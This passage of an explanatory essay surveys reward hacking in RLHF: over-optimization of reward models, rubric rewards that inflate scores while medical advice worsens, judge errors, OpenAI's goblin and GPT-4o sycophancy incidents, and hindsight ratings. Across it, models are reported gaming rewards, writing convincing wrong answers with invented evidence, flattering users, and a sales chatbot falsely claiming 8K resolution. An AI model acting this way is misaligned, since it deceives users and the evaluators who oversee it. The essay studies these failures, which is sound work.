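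The reassuring theorem seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which the true reward did fall. Kwa and colleagues think the theorem's independence assumption fails in practice, because features that earn undeserved reward often make a response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

A bounded reward, such as a check that gives only 0 or 1, rules out this particular failure. GRPO also provides some protection because it divides by the standard deviation, so no response in a group of 16 can have an advantage above 3.87, however extreme its score. But a bad response that gets the highest score still has a positive advantage, so training moves in the wrong direction, though at a limited speed.

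### Why low average error isn't enough

A reward model can also be very accurate on average and still produce a terrible policy. Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 responses from the reference model should score 0 and do, while the other one should score −10 but scores 10. The average error is only 0.002 points, and a test on 2,000 random responses would miss the problem 82% of the time.

At $\beta = 1$, the best policy for the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^{10}$ (about 22,000), so it produces that response 69% of the time. The average true reward falls from about 0 to −6.9. The average error was low before training only because the reference model rarely produced the bad response.

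A guarantee therefore has to cover the responses that the trained policy will write, as well as those in the test data. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that, with enough comparisons, a simple kind of reward model converges on the right reward, but that a policy trained on its estimates can still fail. A pessimistic estimate of the reward avoids this failure if the data cover the relevant responses well enough.

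Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training on the RLHF objective can be extremely slow if the reward model gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores, even when it ranks them perfectly. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can therefore produce a better policy in the same training time. How much the scores vary also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work badly for another.

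### How well do the remedies work?

Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the policy's summaries varied and similar to those the reward model had seen. According to Lambert, it's still the main remedy in practice. But when Gao and colleagues compared runs with different penalties, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At the same distance, a penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold reward, so it worked like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

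To know when to stop training, developers need a measure that the policy isn't training on. Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. It then trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. A growing gap between the two scores shows that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the first model. The comparison can't reveal errors that both models learned from the same raters, such as a shared preference for long answers. Tests with known answers can catch some of these shared errors. The Olmo 3 team, for example, released a version with higher math, code and reasoning scores instead of the one that did best on chat tests scored by models.

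An ensemble combines several reward models, so that exploiting a flaw in one isn't enough to earn a high score. If three models score a response at 2.0, 2.1 and −1.0, the average is still about 1.0, but a cautious developer could use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimization, though in the words of one study's title, they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on similar data can share a mistake and so agree on the wrong score.

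Developers can apply the same caution to the steps of a solution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a method called PURE that bases credit on the lowest step score, so a policy can't raise its reward by adding many easy steps. PURE wouldn't have caught the impossible step that scored 0.973, because the lowest score helps catch a mistake only if the reward model scores that mistake low.

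Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because people judge the responses the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues' law predicts that if developers split training into $k$ equal parts and train a new reward model before each one, the final gold reward rises by $b\,d \log k$. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and $d = 10$, a single reward model gives a gold reward of 4.2, and four in succession give 7.7. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up, and it can't hold for very large $k$. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from their law and didn't test it by training in several rounds. Fresh labels also can't correct a mistake that the raters keep making.

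### Does more conservative training make things worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox*, a June workshop paper, that starting from a more cautious policy makes the damage worse. The opposite would be expected if the damage came from moving too far from the reference model. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They then trained each version further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K math problems. The reward was the average score from three small reward models trained on general preference data, and the true objective was the share of correct answers.

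The team measured the damage by dividing the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then adding up the gap between the two results whenever the reward's was higher. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

This is weak evidence because three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the team reports no repeat runs. The measure is also fragile. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests that the first batch contained no correct answers and that the team divided by almost zero. Any later correct answer would then make the gap very negative and add nothing to the damage, so the low total of 31.1 may be an artifact of the calculation.

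A higher $\beta$ also increased the penalty during reinforcement learning, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points. Sahoo and colleagues' explanation is that conservative training makes a policy's outputs less varied, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. But the three versions' outputs were almost equally varied before reinforcement learning (an entropy of 0.81 to 0.82), and the proof in the paper's appendix implies that a higher $\beta$ should make outputs more varied. The study gives developers a reason to test whether a conservative starting point helps, but it doesn't justify avoiding one.

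### OpenAI's goblins

A reward error can also spread through a company's products without causing an obvious collapse in quality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed at the time, but it investigated after noticing an even bigger increase following GPT-5.4.

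ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, used instructions that called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

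OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so a habit learned in one setting can appear in another. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Rewarded responses contained more creature words, some of these responses became examples for later imitation training, and models trained on them used the words even more. GPT-5.5's imitation data contained many goblins and gremlins, and further searching turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

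OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks, which gives strong evidence that the Nerdy reward favored creature words. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reward to see whether the creature words disappeared. The account also doesn't show that answers became less accurate. The habit lasted through several models even though creature words are unusually easy to count. Employees and users would have had a much harder time noticing if the reward had slightly favored overconfident advice instead.

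OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

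## Can a checklist of criteria stand in for a good decision?

A single score doesn't show why a response received it, so OpenAI had to investigate to learn that one of its rewards favored goblins. A rubric shows the reasons for a score by listing written criteria, usually specific to one prompt, that a judge model checks one by one. Xiaomi, DeepSeek and other developers now use rubrics for requests where a program can't check the response. A response that meets more of the criteria doesn't always contain a better decision.

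### From criteria to a score

The usual method gives each criterion $j$ a weight $w_j$, and sets $c_j$ to 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and to 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a known one, this is the same as a verifiable reward.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the example of how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric has seven items. Two are essential (using the formula and recommending about 150), three are important, one is optional, and one is a pitfall to avoid. In training,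 these categories had weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

A response that recommends 500 milliequivalents but meets the other six items would earn 4.3 of 5.3 points, or 81%. A response that gives the right dose and nothing else would earn 1.9 points, or 36%, with almost half of those points awarded for avoiding the pitfall.

Rubrics still have advantages over a single score. People can read them, and they require neither a trained reward model nor comparisons. Reward models need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics helped judges of every size tell good medical answers from altered copies, and helped small judges most.

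The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, using rubrics that OpenAI models had written from reference answers. They compared this with using a judge that simply rated each response from 1 to 10. The best rubric method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench is itself graded with rubrics, but GPQA-Diamond is not, so the gains weren't limited to tests that resemble the training.

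The best method, though, showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating instead of using a weighted sum. The reference answers also contributed much of the gain. In a smaller experiment, the policy scored 23.9% on HealthBench when the judge had no help, 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had a rubric based on the reference. The policy scored 32.0% when a model wrote the rubrics without the reference.

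### A baby with a fever

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how the weighted sum affects clinical advice. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts, most with 20 to 30 criteria, and measured the result on rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that the team never used in training. It measures whether the response gets the decision right for the particular user.

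Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness dropped 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." Two physician-written criteria apply. The first requires a referral that is urgent enough without being alarmist, and not so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The second requires the response either to seek the information needed to tell whether this is an emergency or to give advice for each likely situation. The trained policy's response was 10,890 characters long and failed both. In another conversation, its advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

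Training leads there because the formula adds a fixed amount to the reward for each criterion met, however hard it is to meet. Deciding whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, but a reminder to drink fluids is easy to add. If the two criteria have equal weights, the policy can get the decision wrong and recover the lost reward by adding the reminder.

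The team could see this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending a risky, unnecessary test did not lower it. For comparison, rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points.

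### What else could explain the fall?

The obvious suspect is length, since the trained policy wrote about four times as much as the original. The team tested this and several other explanations by training more versions of the model:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
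| Weighted sum, shorter limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Neither shortening the answers by 42% nor giving critical criteria more weight helped much. A strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but coverage then rose by less than two points, so the policy had learned little. The choice of judge doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness. A judge from another model family ranked the versions in nearly the same order, and judges that saw the answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical advice.

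The training data weren't the problem, since appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the team trained the model to imitate responses from the same data source. Imitation also did about as well as the team's own remedy on HealthBench's detailed criteria, but scores on medical exam and science questions were lower.

Changing how the same criteria were combined made a clear difference. A single overall rating recovered almost 40% of the loss, and grouping the criteria recovered about a third.

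### Criteria that must all hold

The team's remedy, ProRubric, sorts a long checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision. A group counts only if the response meets all its criteria:

$$s_k = \prod_{i \in \text{group } k} q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted average of the group scores. Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault that voids the group whatever else the response contains, such as delaying urgent care.

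The original rubric for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident had 32 criteria worth 233 points. ProRubric grouped them into recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Under the weighted sum, a response that omits the advice to seek urgent care loses only that criterion's points, but with groups it loses all 59 points for recognizing the emergency.

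This also changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose a group earns its points only when all five of its criteria are met. If the policy meets each of the first four half the time, independently, meeting the fifth earns the points only 6% of the time. If it meets each of the first four 90% of the time, meeting the fifth earns the points 66% of the time. The policy therefore gains much more from completing a nearly finished group than from adding isolated facts.

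ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 without losing coverage, and its answer about the baby's fever was half as long and met both criteria. But 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so a response can make up for a failed emergency group with points from the others. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem essential, since a version with partial credit for each group scored 36.3. None of the better versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

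The effect also depends on the subject. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria without rewording them helped little, and only ProRubric's rewritten groups made a large difference.

The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both coverage and appropriateness. It agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but less well on complex responses. The policies also ran in non-thinking mode, so they wrote no reasoning trace before answering. A trace might help a policy meet the hard criteria by working out the right decision. It might equally help the policy find more easy points, as it did when Bhaskar and colleagues rewarded the word "absolutely". Researchers would need to test separately whether these results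 carry over to reasoning models.

### When the judge is wrong

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts.

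At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members judged unmet. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited something the response only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar fault in medical tasks, "vacuous credit", in which criteria receive high scores even though the required information or action is missing.

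Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that judge errors cause harm, because they planted the errors themselves. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that gave a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Training on health rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. The policy learned to exploit the planted error in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers.

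### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge doesn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the one trained on medical rubrics with the strong judge. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

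The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Such criteria carried about 90% of the weight, while those that check whether claims are true or penalize unwanted content carried less than 9%. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. With training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it, and the team trained only one model in each setting.

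*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the same reversal to the way the points are added, and concludes that the medical criteria aren't to blame. Its own results suggest that both matter. In one experiment, the team added a single criterion to every list, asking the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Under the ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as from grouping the original criteria. With the new criterion, ProRubric reached 43.1 and the single overall rating reached 44.1. (The team doesn't count the criterion as part of its method, because it asks for nearly the same things as the test.)

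*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports more evidence of trade-offs within a rubric. As the total score rose in training, some component scores steadily fell. The paper's remedy is to compare responses on each component separately before combining the results.

### Rubrics that reward a false answer

Models write most training rubrics and can build mistakes into the criteria. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this with 169 tasks that have no honest answer of the kind requested. Each task combines a few documents with pressure to draw a conclusion they don't support. A hidden certificate states what an honest answer may and may not claim. Another 48 tasks look similar but can be answered.

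One task requires a single, definitive probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric in which one criterion gave full marks for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. The rubric also gave 30 of its 100 points for stating a number without hedging. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an explanation that the documents don't support any figure scored 36.

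In the full test, a model writes a rubric from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 then writes an answer designed to score well on the rubric, and a smaller Claude model scores that answer and an honest one. The rubric fails if the designed answer scores at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5, in a final check, finds that the designed answer violates the certificate.

Rubrics from 11 models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the failure rate was 36% to 98%, while rubrics based on the certificates never failed. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat; for example, the failure rate of Claude Sonnet 5's rubrics fell from 67% to 49%.

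The failure rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. When Qin and colleagues kept the same rubrics, answers and scores but changed that model, the failure rate was 33%, 67% or 76%. The test also uses a strong model that can read the rubric and tries to exploit it. A policy in training receives only rewards, so it might take much longer to find the same answers, or never find them.

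Developers can use such attacks to repair a rubric before training. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes responses that meet every criterion but contain a serious fault, then revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France gave full marks to a response that correctly named Paris but placed it in Asia. After several rounds of attack and repair, scoring with the rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The same model writes the attacks and makes the repairs, so it may miss the same faults in both steps.

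### Changing the checklist during training

Even a flawed rubric might do less harm if the policy couldn't rely on the same criteria every time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random share of the criteria at each training step and calculate the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j m_j\, w_j},$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for the criteria they keep and 0 for the others. All responses to a prompt face the same selection in a given step, because GRPO compares them with each other. If every answer opens with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organized", that habit now earns points only some of the time.

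The team trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded the policy on separate tests. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models. On science prompts, every response late in training ran to the length limit.

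Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropout rates between 30% and 50% generally worked best. At 60%, the medical score was slightly lower than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what matters. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also lowered the medical score.

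Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If two criteria state the same requirement, dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes both only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further.

Dropout mostly slows the decline. The peak medical scores were almost identical, at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it, and in both subjects the ordinary run's peak beat the dropout run's later average. Stopping at the peak would therefore have worked better than continuing to train with dropout, but finding the peak normally requires the expensive judge. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. The policy writes responses with the rubric in view, and they measure how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the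 rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores were still rising.

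## What do human raters reward by mistake?

Even a reward model that perfectly predicted raters' choices would reward their mistakes. Suppose someone asks whether to buy a particular used car, and a rater has three minutes to compare two answers. The rater can't inspect the car, won't find out whether it later breaks down, and may care less about the price than the buyer does. But the rater can easily see which answer is longer, friendlier or more certain, and the policy learns to write the kind of answer that wins these comparisons.

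### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained it with PPO, using either a reward model made for this task from human judgments or a general one made from Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model wrote programs. A pilot study had found that people check such programs with about 2.4 simple tests on average, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. (Each problem had 34 tests on average.)

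People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
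|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely increased. With the task-specific reward model, people's judgments of the answers were less accurate than random guessing.

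After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read and better at passing the evaluators' own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the team rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

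Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training setup may explain much of this. The code cut the passages so short that the policy lacked the information to answer about 88% of the questions, and the reward model was never given the passage. The policy could therefore learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to be right. They repeated the run that used the general reward model with full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

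Wen's group replied that they had left the passage out deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues also repeated only one of the three setups, without human evaluators. The original human results therefore remain good evidence that a policy can learn to write wrong answers that people accept, even when those people can read the passage. They are much weaker evidence that this happens when the reward model has enough information to check the answer.

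One remedy is to help raters check answers. A language model can point to the sentence in a passage that contradicts an answer, write more tests for a program, or debate another model in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such help hasn't tested it on misleading errors. The rater also has to judge the model's criticism, which is easier if it quotes the passage than if it only gives an opinion.

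### Longer answers

Raters may reward an extra paragraph because it contains a warning the user needs, or just because it looks thorough. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a reward model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes led a policy to write longer but worse answers. They also cite evidence that people overlook flaws in wordy answers.

Reward models can also develop a length bias that doesn't come from raters. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data after swapping the labels on a random share of the pairs. With the original labels, the correlation between a response's score and its length was 0.16. Swapping half the labels removed all their information about quality and length, but the correlation rose to 0.39. A reward model may therefore rely on length when it has little else to learn from. Matching the lengths of preferred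 and rejected responses, as DeepSeek did for R1, prevents a model from learning this bias from the labels but may not remove it completely.

### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, by agreeing with them when they are wrong or flattering them. The Decoder describes someone asking whether it was okay to hang their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

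Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, yet participants rated the sycophantic responses as better. Training a model on those ratings would have rewarded the harmful responses.

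*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examines whether Anthropic's helpfulness data rewards sycophancy. The researchers labeled each response for features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then tested how well each feature predicted which responses people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. People also favored truthful responses, so training on the data encourages both truthfulness and agreement with the user.

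But users are often right, so agreement is often appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, therefore used a model to grade the validity of the user's claim and how much each response agreed with it. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The last column below gives the first percentage minus the third for only the moral and interpersonal claims graded as invalid.

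| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equal | Preferred response agrees less | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Chatbot Arena's voters are users who judge answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment's raters come from five countries and took part in a project on differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters' roles and instructions affect how much they reward agreement, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

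Even a weak preference for agreement could have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this amplification, and the standard RLHF objective gives a rough estimate of its size. Excluding ties, people in the Anthropic data chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.36 points under the Bradley-Terry model. If the two responses differ in nothing else that affects the score, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the more agreeable response by about 35. A model that gave that response 50% of the time before training would then give it 97% of the time.

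*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that more preference data can't solve the problem, because the question "which response is better?" doesn't separate quality from agreement. The Community Alignment results count against the strongest version of this claim, because raters there answered a similar question and slightly preferred responses that agreed less with invalid moral claims.

### How much sycophancy comes from preference training?

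In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. They measured how often the models showed three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer when the user objected, agreeing with the user's stated opinions, and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice. After imitation training alone, every score was already at least 92% of its level after the preference stage. The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but lowered it in four others, so the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points.

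The largest increase came after a final stage of RLVR, when OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role and that developers should also look for sycophancy in the data they use for imitation.

The study doesn't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause. Developers often train models to imitate responses from preference-trained models, so raters' tastes can enter at that stage. All three models were also trained on preferences with DPO or a similar method, which gave them less opportunity to learn that agreement is rewarded than reinforcement learning would have.

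Model judges can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a large set of values for those most likely to make a judge favor agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model with rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained with the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than the others. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

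### What current models do

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that 2023-style tests have become too easy for frontier models. *Pander Score* (2026) instead measures how much a model's expressed confidence in a claim changes with the view implied by the user's prompt. Among leading models in June, scores in conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. All 18 models tested deferred much more when the prompt was an instruction.

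Personal information can increase sycophancy too. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to reliably prevent sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five reasoning models on questions about images and found no consistent relationship between the length of the reasoning trace and sycophancy in the answer.

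Scores from different sycophancy tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models respond quite differently when a user asks a question instead of stating an opinion, and that researchers often rely on model judges without checking them against people's perceptions of sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

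Before launch, a few expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but it did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial wasn't an independent check on the new reward, because both depended on what users liked at the time.

OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it doesn't report training a version without the user ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much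 on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

### Ratings after the outcome

A user who has just received advice can only guess how well it will work, and the advice itself influences that guess. To address this, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows the rater a simulated outcome of the advice before asking for a rating.

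In the main experiment, a shop's chatbot had the prices and features of three products. The customer had only some of this information and needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. A larger language model played the customer, talked to the chatbot and chose what to buy. For ordinary preference training, the same model then picked which of two conversations it preferred. For hindsight training, it was first told whether the purchase met the requirement. The chatbot could still talk the customer into buying the wrong television, but it couldn't affect whether that television met the requirement.

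The team scored each customer's outcome. Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when another suitable television cost $800 scored 0.8. As ordinary training continued, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained the ordinary way falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

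Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Result for the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

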